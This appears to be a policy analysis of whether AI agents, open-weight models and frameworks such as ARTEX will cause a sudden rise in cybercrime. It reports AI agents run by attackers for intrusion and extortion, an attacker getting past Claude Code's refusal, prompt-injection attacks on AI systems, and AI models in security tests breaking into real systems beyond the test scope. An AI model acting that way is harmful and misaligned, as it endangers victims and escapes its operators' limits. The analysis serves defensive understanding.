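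Kimi K3 is freely available but too large to run on a laptop. Its files take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so most users would have to rent powerful computers or pay someone else to run the model. This is affordable. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Stolen accounts and illegal resale

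Criminals don't have to wait for open weights if they can get access to a closed model. Martin reports that the NCSC partly blames "illegal API resellers" for the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks. These resellers sell access to a model through accounts that aren't the buyer's, which hides the buyer from the developer and means the buyer loses less when the developer closes an account. The model's safeguards still apply, so resellers shorten the access delay only for requests that the safeguards allow.

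An account in one of the trusted-access programmes would be worth much more, because the developer has relaxed the safeguards for it. About 200 organisations were due to have access to Mythos Preview after the June expansion, and with so many participants even a small risk at each one adds up. If each had a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) that an outsider would get in through a stolen login or a dishonest employee, the chance of this happening to at least one of them within a year would be about 87%.

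Developers monitor these accounts and can close them, so such access would probably be brief and serve few people. A few days could be enough for one gang to do serious harm, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours for a whole network. But such brief access couldn't support an industry the way an open model can.

### A dated estimate

If open models match Mythos Preview after AISI's usual gap of four to seven months, counted from 7 April 2026, criminals would have a model that capable between early August and early November. But AISI cautions that its figure doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If open models only followed the old trend, they would need another seven months to make up Mythos Preview's lead, so the delay would be 11 to 14 months and end between March and June 2027.

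K3.1 Pro is evidence that open-weight developers moved faster than the old trend. Its weights came out almost seven months after Mythos Preview, and its exploit score looks competitive. Its ability to carry out long attacks is less certain, because Kimi K3 was still five steps short of Mythos Preview's average in July. A delay of eight months allows a little more time for that ability to catch up, and gives a date of 7 December 2026 for criminals getting an equal model.

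The table shows how the date changes with the delay. It includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, and closed models' lead if the length of task they can handle doubles every 4.7 months.

| Access delay | Open model equal to Mythos Preview | Open model equal to GPT-6 Astra | Closed models' lead in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 August 2026 | January 2027 | 1.8 times |
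| 8 months | 7 December 2026 | May 2027 | 3.3 times |
| 12 months | 7 April 2027 | September 2027 | 5.9 times |

With a four-month delay, criminals would have had a Mythos-level model since August, but there is little evidence that they did. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC did see a marked rise in attacks over the autumn, but it found that the attackers' tools gave them no new capability, so those attacks apparently didn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview.

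A twelve-month delay would give defenders until April 2027, and the extra four months would help organisations that are slow to install updates. The delay would last that long only if K3.1 Pro is much worse at carrying out whole attacks than at writing exploits, and no better open model appears over the winter.

Delaying access postpones a jump but doesn't necessarily make it more gradual. Criminals would gain the new ability in small steps if open models improved that way, but Moonshot went from 33% with Kimi K3 to 81% with K3.1 Pro in 100 days, with no release in between. Everyone who wanted the better model could download it on the same day, as with the NSA's tools in 2017.

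## ARTEX and intrusions run by AI agents

The attackers behind the rise of autumn 2026 apparently didn't need the strongest models. Many combined cheap ones with an agentic attack framework, which is software that lets AI agents carry out the stages of a network intrusion under a person's direction. The best known, ARTEX, became public in the summer of 2026, but free frameworks such as PentAGI and HexStrike AI were already public in 2025. Three cases from before ARTEX show how much of the work attackers could already hand over to AI and what people still had to do.

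### Extortion, espionage and firewalls

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The operator threatened to publish the files rather than encrypting them, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The agent searched for ways in, collected passwords, picked the files to steal, read the victims' financial records to estimate how much they could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. The operator set the aims, gave the agent standing instructions, and presumably dealt with the victims and collected any money.

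This case appears to count against Lyne and MacColl's argument that ransomware gangs are limited by the work of choosing victims, setting demands and negotiating, because AI did part of that work for a single person. But Anthropic published the size of the demands, and a large demand takes no more work to write than a small one. Without knowing how many victims paid, we can't tell whether the operator had overcome this limit or, like Cl0p in 2023, had more victims than they could handle.

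In November 2025 Anthropic described a more automated campaign by a group it believed worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets, built the system around the model and approved the important steps, at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. They also had to check the results, because the model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

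If people's time is what limits the number of intrusions, and AI does a share *s* of the work, the same staff can carry out more intrusions by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*)

The factor is five at 80%, ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%. Going from no automation to 80% adds less than going from 90% to 99%, so steady progress in automation could produce a sudden rise in intrusions near the end, when people have almost nothing left to do. The share of work automated isn't the same as the share of time saved, though, and checking a model's mistakes could take up much of the time that remains.

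The third case involved less automation but many more victims. In February 2026 Amazon's security researchers reported that a Russian-speaking person or small group seeking money had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which control traffic between a company's network and the internet, in over 55 countries. The campaign lasted between five and six weeks, so the attackers got into about 15 devices a day. They exploited weak passwords on login pages that anyone could reach, rather than a flaw in the product. They used AI services to help plan the attacks and write the tools, but they ran the tools and decided where to go next themselves.

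Amazon judged that these attackers had limited skill. They usually gave up on well-defended networks and moved on to easier ones. Inside some networks they seemed to be preparing for ransomware, but preparation alone brings in no money. The case is still good evidence that AI increased the number of attempts, since a few mediocre hackers would have struggled to write and run so many tools without it.

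### A month from release to misuse

ARTEX packages much of this work as a finished product. Its developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, published it free on the code-sharing site GitHub for authorised penetration testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents pursue it with little further input. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one from an outside supplier.

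*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates ARTEX's release to August, but the FBI's own alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dates it to July. The alert also estimates that 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had starred the project within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ended when the developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, the release came around 30 July, which would explain the disagreement.

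The FBI says malicious use began in August at the latest, so the adoption lag, counting from 30 July, was about a month at most and may have been only days. The first for-profit group with a known starting month is Storm-3358, which began using ARTEX against financial companies in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). Its lag was two to three months. By comparison, the makers of the Retefe banking malware took nearly five months to add EternalBlue to it.

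The lag looks longer if we start from the first suitable AI agent, but it was still only months. Anthropic released Claude Code for testing in February 2025, and the extortionist was using it by that summer.

With such short lags, defenders gain nearly all of their time from the access delay. This applies to finished tools that fit what attackers already do. A new kind of crime might still take years to develop.

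The access delay was short in this case. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. A weaker model was good enough once somebody had built the software around it, so the autumn attacks aren't evidence that open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview.

After reports of misuse, the developer issued a statement on 8 October denying responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX, and withdrew it from GitHub. This was too late to stop its spread, because people had already made copies and modified versions that, as with EternalBlue, nobody could recall. A commercial edition called ARTEX PRO was also available.

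Two weeks later, on 22 October, the European Commission detected the first signs of an attack on its own systems. On 19 November it confirmed an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. POLITICO had reported that the EU's computer emergency team had identified ARTEX. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) describes more than ten days of trouble with payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation.

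The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so some of the disruption probably came from the response, as it did in the NHS during WannaCry. Investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand, so although the attack harmed the Commission, it isn't evidence that anyone made money.

### Counting consoles

An ARTEX user controls the agents through a web page called a console. Some users leave theirs open to the internet, where researchers can find it. In early November, Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reported that Censys, a company that scans the internet, had detected 1,465 computers with an exposed console. The FBI's alert of 13 November put the number at over 1,600. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) then reported 8,427, of which 7,596 had first appeared after ARTEX was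 withdrawn from GitHub.

These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that use of ARTEX grew fivefold in a month. Censys counted consoles that were visible at about the same time. The larger figure is a running total of internet addresses, collected from 1 June to 24 November according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). A console can be counted again each time it moves to a new address, and rented computers often change address.

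If 1,600 consoles had been running throughout the 47 days between the withdrawal and 24 November, and each had changed address every ten days, they would have appeared at about 7,500 addresses, almost exactly the number reported, without any growth in the number of consoles. We don't know how often consoles actually changed address. The number of consoles probably did grow, because only 831 addresses had appeared before the withdrawal, but it could have grown much less than fivefold.

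The count also includes copies run by security researchers studying ARTEX and by companies testing their own defences. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the copies found by early November were in use alongside other malicious tools. That would be about 150 of Censys's 1,465. Some of these could still belong to professional testers, who use many of the same programs as attackers.

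On the other hand, a careful criminal would keep the console hidden, so scans could miss the most capable users. A criminal can also use one console to attack many organisations. The count of 8,427 is good evidence that the withdrawal failed to remove ARTEX from circulation, but it is a poor measure of how many criminals use it.

### Different levels of change

By early December, several government agencies had issued warnings that seem to conflict. The FBI warned on 13 November that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. In some intrusions, attackers took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, meaning powers like an administrator's.

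The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published eleven days later, is much less alarming. Martin reports that the British agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness with ordinary tools. Their activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect. The agency thought good basic security could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

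The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took a similar view on 30 November. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) mentions "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA found that attackers were using the same techniques against the same vulnerabilities, but faster, against more organisations and by more varied routes.

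On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) extended the warning about ARTEX to the whole class of such frameworks and described a "broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that American agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the FBI wasn't claiming that criminals had a system cleverer than people.

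The warnings fit together once we sort them by the level of change they describe.

| Level | What the agencies reported |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best AI models have made a "major step change" (NCSC, 1 December), but attackers use familiar techniques (NCSC, CISA) |
| Access | People with little expertise can obtain a tool that runs complex attacks (FBI alert in JC Post) |
| Use | AI-assisted attacks have risen since September (NCSC) and hit many sectors (CISA, FBI) |
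| Harm | Some attacks caused downtime or gave attackers a foothold (NCSC), but none of these warnings gives total losses |

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) is the source for the NCSC's report of downtime and footholds. The autumn's jump, if it was one, seems to have been mainly in access and use. The NCSC's wording can obscure this, because it called the frameworks "an uplift in capability" while finding that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker didn't already have. Both can be true, because an agent can do more with a common tool than a person can. It searches exhaustively, learns at once from each failure and costs little to run.

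There is less evidence for the claim about minimal expertise than for the claim about speed. Most known ARTEX users are experienced. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including well-known Chinese and North Korean ones, and finds that they used it "to accelerate their existing workflows". Microsoft mostly names established groups, so its list would miss many beginners. RAND's retest and the FortiGate case make the FBI's claim plausible, but neither shows how many ARTEX users could not have attacked anyone before.

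There may be an exception to the finding that nothing is new. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) cites Amazon research in which Chinese hackers allegedly used another framework, Cairn, to find a previously unknown software flaw while breaking into universities in Asia. If criminals can repeat this, installing every available update will protect organisations less well than it does now.

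### Can a noisy attack be too fast to stop?

The NCSC stressed that agents are easy to detect, while the FBI stressed that defenders have little time to respond. The FBI's first alert makes both points: the agents' traffic may well set off alarms, but the attackers can finish before anyone acts.

If a company has security staff only from nine to five on weekdays, a three-hour attack that starts at a random time has a 67% chance of beginning and ending while nobody is at work. A three-day attack must overlap with working hours, because the longest gap, over the weekend, is 64 hours. Both attacks might set off the same alarms, but only the slower one is sure to give staff a chance to respond while it is under way. The FBI therefore advises organisations to automate the first steps of their response, such as cancelling stolen passwords and cutting off affected computers, and have staff review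 them afterwards.

Three hours is an upper limit for some of the fastest intrusions, not an average. People could already attack quickly. The security company CrowdStrike calculated that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes to get from the first computer they controlled to another. That figure covers a shorter part of the attack, so the two aren't directly comparable, but it is a reason not to treat three hours as a sudden jump in speed. The number of attacks one group can run at once has probably changed more than the speed has.

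The noise may also be temporary. Developers of testing tools have little reason to make them quiet when the tester has the owner's permission. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

### How large was the autumn rise?

Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) says that in September the most advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompts to AI agents. By 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said in its title that this activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Neither that phrase nor the NCSC's "marked rise" can be converted into a number of years of growth.

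According to Greig, companies that help victims after a break-in told Reuters at the end of November that they had seen roughly 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than last year. Whether that is a discontinuity depends on the earlier trend, and estimates of the growth in ransomware attacks in 2025 ranged from 8% to 50%. The table converts the rise into years of growth at those rates and subtracts the year that actually passed.

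| Earlier growth per year | Years ahead of trend if breaches rose 30% | Years ahead of trend if breaches doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 50% | −0.4 | 0.7 |

The answers range from slightly behind the trend to eight years ahead of it. The companies may not be typical either, since those with the most work have the most to tell a reporter. AI also did not necessarily cause every extra breach. When a string of outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks in mid-November, many people wondered whether ARTEX was involved, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence of a link.

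One busy month also can't show whether the rise will last. The NCSC's account gives a reason to expect part of it to fade. Organisations have left mistakes in place for years, such as a forgotten digital key, and agents can now find them in minutes. Attackers can draw on this large backlog at first, but as it shrinks they depend more on new mistakes.

Suppose that organisations make 1,000 such mistakes a month. Each month they repair 4% of those still in place, and attackers find and exploit another 1%. The stock of mistakes then stays at 20,000, with 200 break-ins a month. If AI agents raise the attackers' share to 16%, break-ins jump 16-fold to 3,200 in the first month. The stock then shrinks towards 5,000, and break-ins fall towards 800 a month, four times the original rate. Most of that fall happens within a year.

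These numbers are invented, but they show how the same change can cause both a spike and a lasting rise. EternalBlue caused mainly a spike because it relied on a single flaw, which companies gradually patched, whereas people keep making new mistakes. Defenders can reduce the lasting rise by searching for mistakes faster. If they also used AI to repair 16% of the mistakes each month, break-ins would settle at 500 instead of 800.

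### What criminals have earned

Much of the documented use of ARTEX is espionage. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how Storm-0940, a group based in China, attacked the backup service of the software company ConnectWise. The FBI counted attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of the service's customers, not all of which necessarily succeeded. CrowdStrike linked an October campaign against more than 200 organisations to Vapor Panda, another group associated with China. These operations show how many targets a group can attempt with AI agents, but they shouldn't count as profit-driven crime.

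The clearest criminal case is in South Korea, where attackers seeking money stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Storm-3358, the group that Microsoft saw attacking financial companies, works from Cambodia. *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* (Jones, 2026) reports that the group used ARTEX together with conventional tools, then installed remote-control programs on the victims' computers. Neither case has a published figure for the criminals' earnings.

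ARTEX automates an intrusion from finding a way in to taking the data. People still pick the targets and supervise the agents, as they did with JADEPUFFER, and a criminal must then turn the data into money. So ARTEX is only part of the packaged gang that Hughes and colleagues imagined. Access to companies' networks was cheap before ARTEX appeared, so making it even cheaper may add little to ransomware income.

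Two schemes that Amazon reported in November are more interesting because they go beyond breaking in. In one, criminals used live deepfakes to try to pass the identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. A supply of accounts in false names would help them launder money, one of the steps that AI has so far done little to improve. But exchanges can freeze suspicious accounts later, and an attempt to pass the checks doesn't show that the criminals withdrew any money.

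In the other scheme, attackers stole the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI models, then used them to run agents that searched for more keys. The operation could grow without any ransom or bank transfer because the stolen keys gave the attackers the AI access they needed to continue.

Such a scheme grows if each stolen key leads to more than one new key, on average, before its owner cancels it. If a key lasts two days and leads to 1.2 more, the number of working keys grows by 20% every two days, or about 15-fold in a month. If owners cancel keys after one day and each leads to only 0.6 more, the operation shrinks and eventually stops. A small improvement in the agents could therefore have a sudden effect if it raised the number of new keys per stolen key from just below one to just above it. Growth would slow as badly protected keys ran out.

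Thieves could also make money by selling stolen keys to the illegal resellers that the NCSC partly blames for the autumn attacks, but there is no public evidence that these thieves did so.

The lack of income figures is weak evidence that the attackers earned little. Coveware's latest ransom data end in September, before Storm-3358 began using ARTEX, and criminals who stole files in November may still be negotiating or looking for a buyer.

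## What the cases show together, and the argument for gradual change

The table compares the eight cases. The forum study and RAND's trial are research, not crimes, so their rows give what the researchers measured.

| Case | Adoption lag | Bottleneck removed | Shape of growth | Limit reached | Level of any jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 24 years from the first example | Collecting payment | Almost nothing before 2013, fourfold rise in 2020, roughly flat since | Victims able and willing to pay | Harm |
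| Denial-of-service attacks for hire | About two weeks for Mirai's code | The customer's lack of skill | About 68% a year in 2017 and 2018 | Customers for booters, unprotected devices for Mirai | Access |
| EternalBlue | 10 to 18 days | Getting into unpatched computers | A spike within three months | Updates, and victims who didn't pay | Access, then harm |
| Fraud with generated text, voices and faces | Unclear, perhaps in use by 2019 | Time spent on each victim | All reported US losses up about 27% a year | Accounts to receive the money | None visible |
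| Crime forums (research) | Almost none for Claude as a programming aid | None found for beginners | Mentions of Claude rose steeply in early 2026 | Buyers for the finished software | Use |
| RAND's trial (research) | Not measured | Getting started | 18 points more novices finished the easiest attack, possibly by chance | The harder attacks | None with chatbots, capability once agents did the work |
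| Mythos Preview | No known criminal use, access delay of perhaps 8 months | Finding and exploiting flaws | About seven months ahead of trend | Restricted release | Capability |
| ARTEX | About a month at most | Labour for running many intrusions | Breaches perhaps 30% to 100% above last year's | Not yet known | Access and use |

The dates don't show a steady trend towards faster adoption, although the lag seems to have shrunk from decades to weeks. Criminals took up Mirai's code and EternalBlue within weeks in 2016 and 2017, years before ChatGPT. Like ARTEX, these were free, finished tools that suited something attackers already did. Ransomware took much longer because its makers also needed a way to collect the money. The lag seems to depend mainly on how much else criminals still need to make the business work when the technology arrives.

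Somebody put working code online for Mirai, EternalBlue and ARTEX, and each release brought a jump in access, but none has visibly raised criminals' income. Three cases can't establish a rule. Even if every such release had a 50% chance of raising income sharply, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of the three did. ARTEX has also been public for only about four months.

Criminals' income can also jump without any new technique, as it did when ransom payments rose sharply in 2020. Attacks can cause a jump in damage while earning little, as those using EternalBlue did.

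### Attacks that stayed in the laboratory

These cases are a biased sample. Ransomware, Mirai and EternalBlue are well known because attackers used them so much. Methods that criminals ignored have no victims, so nobody writes their history.

In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads one row of a memory chip over and over, which can change the data in a neighbouring row because the cells are packed so closely. *SoK* (2022), a survey of the subject, describes this as interference between circuits, which an attacker can use to alter data that should be off limits. *Rowhammer.js* (2015) demonstrated an attack that ran from a web page and could take full control of a visitor's computer. Most memory modules of the type then common were vulnerable, and the paper warned that websites could attack millions of machines at once.

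*RowHammer and Beyond* (2019) reports that researchers had by then published tens of papers with practical Rowhammer attacks. Yet Hughes and colleagues cite Rowhammer as an example of a complex attack that rarely appears in real cybercrime. The flaw remains, and *SoK* found newer, denser chips more susceptible to it. Criminals probably ignored it because stealing a password is much easier.

Prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read, may be another example. Users got early company chatbots to give away data or free services. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users discussed such attacks almost only when repeating the news. But in the Semperis survey, 44% of ransomware victims said that attackers had exploited their AI agents or systems, so criminals may already be using this method outside the open forums.

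Suppose that researchers publish 50 workable attack methods in a decade and criminals take up five of them. A history of famous crimes would include only those five, so adoption would look certain even though criminals adopted only one method in ten. The average lag would also be misleading, because it would leave out the 45 methods that criminals have not yet used. Criminals took 17 years to take up Young and Yung's design for ransomware, and in 2005 it would have looked as much like a laboratory curiosity as Rowhammer does now.

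AI could let criminals use some of these methods sooner by supplying the expertise they require. But a criminal with a capable AI agent will still prefer the easiest way in, and there are still many easy ways in.

### Who expects what

Hughes and colleagues, at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, make the fullest case for gradual change. They think AI is intensifying crime-as-a-service rather than replacing it. Jiwon Lim reaches a similar conclusion in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, written in response to the announcement of Mythos Preview. Lim argues that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, but that fully autonomous attacks remain mostly an aspiration.

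Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, made a much stronger claim at a conference in October 2025. He said that AI lets middle-ranking groups grow in ways they otherwise couldn't, and that many criminal groups "now have nation-state-type capabilities". Nextgov's *AI has leveled the field between cybercriminals and nation-state hackers* (2025) summarises this as near-equal footing between criminal groups and powers like China and Russia.

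The two sides agree on who gains most. CSIS also picks out middle-ranking groups, such as the ransomware gang Akira, which has hit more than 250 organisations. Such groups know enough to check what an AI system produces, but they used to lack the staff to work at scale. The two sides disagree about how far AI has closed the gap with states. The published remarks contain no measurements, and Leatherman added that China was using AI to expand its own operations, so states may be keeping their lead.

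"Capability" here can mean the scale of attacks or the skill to discover and exploit new flaws. A gang that attacks hundreds of organisations at once resembles a state agency in its reach, but that doesn't mean it could develop another EternalBlue. Leatherman spoke mainly of scale, and ARTEX, which appeared nine months later, supports that part of the claim. There is much less evidence that criminals can match states in discovering new flaws.

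Leatherman may not have meant a sudden change either. In September 2026 he said that cybercrime and state hacking were "continuing to increase in complexity, sophistication and tempo" (Matishak, 2026, *FBI puts its cyber strategy on paper*). That month his deputy, Jason Bilnoski, spoke of an exponential increase in attackers' use of AI (CyberScoop, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). Exponential growth at a constant rate can be very fast, but it doesn't involve a sudden jump.

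The gradualists' argument rests on five claims: criminals adopt technology slowly, technical skill isn't what limits them, services already sell what AI offers, criminals can't get access to the strongest models, and defence and saturation absorb any growth.

### Do criminals adopt technology slowly?

The long histories of ransomware and Rowhammer are the best evidence that criminals can be slow to adopt new techniques. Hacker culture adds to the delay. Hackers gain status through skill, and Hughes and colleagues found that members of the forums most devoted to programming often regard using AI as a betrayal of the craft. They claim to recognise AI-written code by its style. Many newcomers want the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and have little interest in learning from a chatbot.

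But attackers adopted ARTEX within about a month, and forum programmers started using Claude at the same time as everyone else. CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. That count can rise because groups that were already active start using AI, so it is better evidence of quick adoption than of additional attacks.

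Gradualists can reply that a tool is easier to adopt than a new business. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly create new kinds of crime, but it gives little reason to doubt that existing kinds will suddenly increase.

### Is technical skill the bottleneck?

Most intrusions don't require much technical skill. CSIS reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that weak identity checks played a part in almost 90% of the cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated. Many attackers log in with stolen passwords. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems outside the tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

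Hughes and colleagues argue that success in cybercrime depends more on organisation, administration and business sense than on programming. But if so, an AI system that is good at running a business could change crime more than one that is good at hacking. The researchers point out that lawful companies are putting much of their AI effort into such work, and that tools for managing projects, money or servers would suit a criminal business too. In the first half of 2026, the few AI agents that forum users discussed mostly did routine upkeep and ran bots.

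The reply is that much of this work is a contest with other people. Platforms close fake accounts and set new rules, and the operators look for ways around those rules. Since January 2026, forum users have shown more interest in phone farms, which are collections of real phones that make automated accounts seem to belong to different people. An agent can do this work faster, but the platforms can change their rules again.

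Criminals also still need some skill to notice an AI system's mistakes. CSIS describes two families of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, that share encryption flaws from templates written by WormGPT. Their makers apparently didn't notice the flaws or couldn't fix them. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, so this obstacle will probably shrink.

Overall, the claim holds for hacking skill, but it supports gradual change only as long as AI remains much better at breaking into networks than at running the rest of a criminal business.

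### Do services already sell what AI offers?

Criminals can rent a denial-of-service attack for $10 to $20 and buy access to a company's network for a few hundred dollars. AI tools have to compete with these cheap, proven services, and often compete badly. CSIS mentions Xanthorox, an AI service that charges as little as $300 for malicious code with instructions, but finds that the output of such tools often contains serious errors.

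But a low price doesn't mean a buyer can get as much help as they want. The same essay describes a capable attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 using Claude Code and ChatGPT. The tools let one person scout hundreds of servers and improve the attacks quickly. Someone hiring people instead would have had to find several specialists and trust them all.

Falling prices already suggested that ransomware gangs aren't short of access, and brokers' income suggests that gangs could already buy more than they used. Brokers received at least $14 million in 2025. At an average price of $1,000, that would have paid for 14,000 ways into companies, about one and a half times the 9,000 or so victims that gangs now list in a year. This estimate is rough because prices vary and other criminals buy access too.

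Distrust of sellers also holds back paid AI services. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams after January 2026, mostly by people pretending to resell access to Claude. Free software like ARTEX avoids that problem.

### Are the strongest models out of reach?

In the spring of 2026, CSIS could cite Mythos Preview, which developed working exploits in 72.4% of its attempts and was available only to selected companies. But such a restriction delays wider access by months, not years, and ARTEX's users managed with much cheaper models. Safeguards didn't stop the attacker in Mexico for long either, who took only 40 minutes to get past Claude Code's refusal to scout the targets and begin the live operation.

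That case involved one determined and capable person, and many forum users have found jailbreaking far harder. But the case shows that safeguards can work against most criminals and still fail against the few who would do the most damage.

A better defence of the claim is that attackers need a model that finds flaws before defenders have repaired them, so their strength relative to defenders at the time matters more than the model's absolute strength. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received patches for more than a thousand flaws in a single month. By the time criminals get a model as good as Mythos Preview, defenders may already have patched the flaws it finds most easily. The delay is then useful even though it is temporary,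 provided that people install the updates.

### Do defence and saturation absorb the growth?

Ransomware is the best evidence for gradual change. Gangs list more victims than ever, but their total income is no higher than in 2020, because more victims refuse to pay. Familiar defences also still work. Bilnoski told CyberScoop that the measures that would have prevented past attacks will prevent those of the next 18 months.

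Even so, Britain's NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, explained why in a September 2026 post that Martin describes. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and automated tools do well with such clear results. Defenders often can't tell whether an action has helped. An attacker usually loses nothing when an attack fails, but defenders work on systems that people are using, where a bad update or firewall rule can cause the outage they wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to approve risky defensive steps, which slows defenders down.

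The agency nevertheless judges in its annual review, published in November, that "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. These judgements are compatible if defenders need time and money to use their advantage, and the agency warns in the review that they will have to invest. A government trial of AI for finding weaknesses, Project DROMOS, was meant to last four weeks but went on to find hundreds of possible problems in live government systems. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, also thinks the long-term effect could be good if technology suppliers use such tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

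The period in between is the difficult one. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* describes the NCSC's concern that AI will quickly uncover decades of hidden flaws, forcing organisations to install a rush of updates. Attackers also learn from each update that there was a flaw to fix, and CSIS finds that they now start scanning within minutes of an announcement.

An organisation is exposed to a newly announced flaw only if attackers can exploit it before the update is in place:

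days of exposure = days to install the update − days to build an exploit

If the result is negative, the exposure is zero. Suppose a company installs updates after 20 days and attackers need 25 days to build an exploit. The company is safe, and it stays safe if AI cuts the attackers' time to 21 days. At 15 days, the company is exposed for five days per flaw, and at 5 days it is exposed for 15. A patch wave multiplies this by the number of flaws. Attackers' steady progress therefore has no effect on this company until exploits take less than 20 days to build, after which the effect becomes large.

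In early November 2026, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but these used old kinds of weakness. So the patch wave had arrived by autumn, apparently without the feared wave of attacks on newly patched flaws.

AI may also weaken police action, which helped hold ransomware back. Investigators recognise groups partly by how they write and program, and CSIS warns that AI can erase these habits. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests in its warning of 5 December. That is weak evidence of a problem, because the campaigns it described had begun only in October and investigations take time.

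### Could a jump come even if all five claims are true?

The five claims describe what criminals do and lack today, but the conclusion is about how fast crime will change. The strength of that conclusion depends partly on whether it requires all five claims or only one. Suppose each claim has an 85% chance of remaining true for the next two years, independently of the others. If gradual change requires all five, the chance that they all remain true is only 44% (0.85⁵). If any one is enough to prevent a jump, the chance that all five fail is less than one in 10,000 (0.15⁵).

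Some of these obstacles reinforce each other. A gang that can't launder more money gains little from a stronger model. But the claims probably wouldn't fail independently, because one advance could undermine three of them. An AI agent that could run a whole criminal business would need little adaptation, would take over the organisational work that now limits gangs, and would replace services that depend on trust.

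Hughes and colleagues suggest that they may have found so few new criminal markets because most lawful companies haven't yet managed to automate whole jobs with agents. They expect such markets to emerge if companies succeed. On this view, criminals follow lawful business, so crime could change quickly if lawful business did.

A jump in harm doesn't even require any of the claims to fail. Suppose that a team that helps companies after break-ins can handle 100 cases a month. If cases arrive at random and the team deals with them one at a time, a standard result from queueing theory gives

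average months to resolve a case = 1 / (capacity − new cases per month)

With 80 new cases a month, the average time to resolve one is a day and a half. If AI lets attackers make 10% more attempts and succeed 8% more often, new cases rise to 95 a month and the average quadruples to six days. Another 4% increase in cases brings them to 99 a month, and the average eventually reaches a month. Intruders then have longer to steal files and victims stay offline longer, although attackers have improved only slightly and nobody has invented a new kind of crime.

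The formula exaggerates what would happen, because a real team would hire people or turn cases away. Leatherman similarly told reporters that the FBI has to set priorities because it can't handle everything. When investigators have more cases than they can take on, victims of smaller crimes are the most likely to go without help.

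## Indicators that would signal a sudden change

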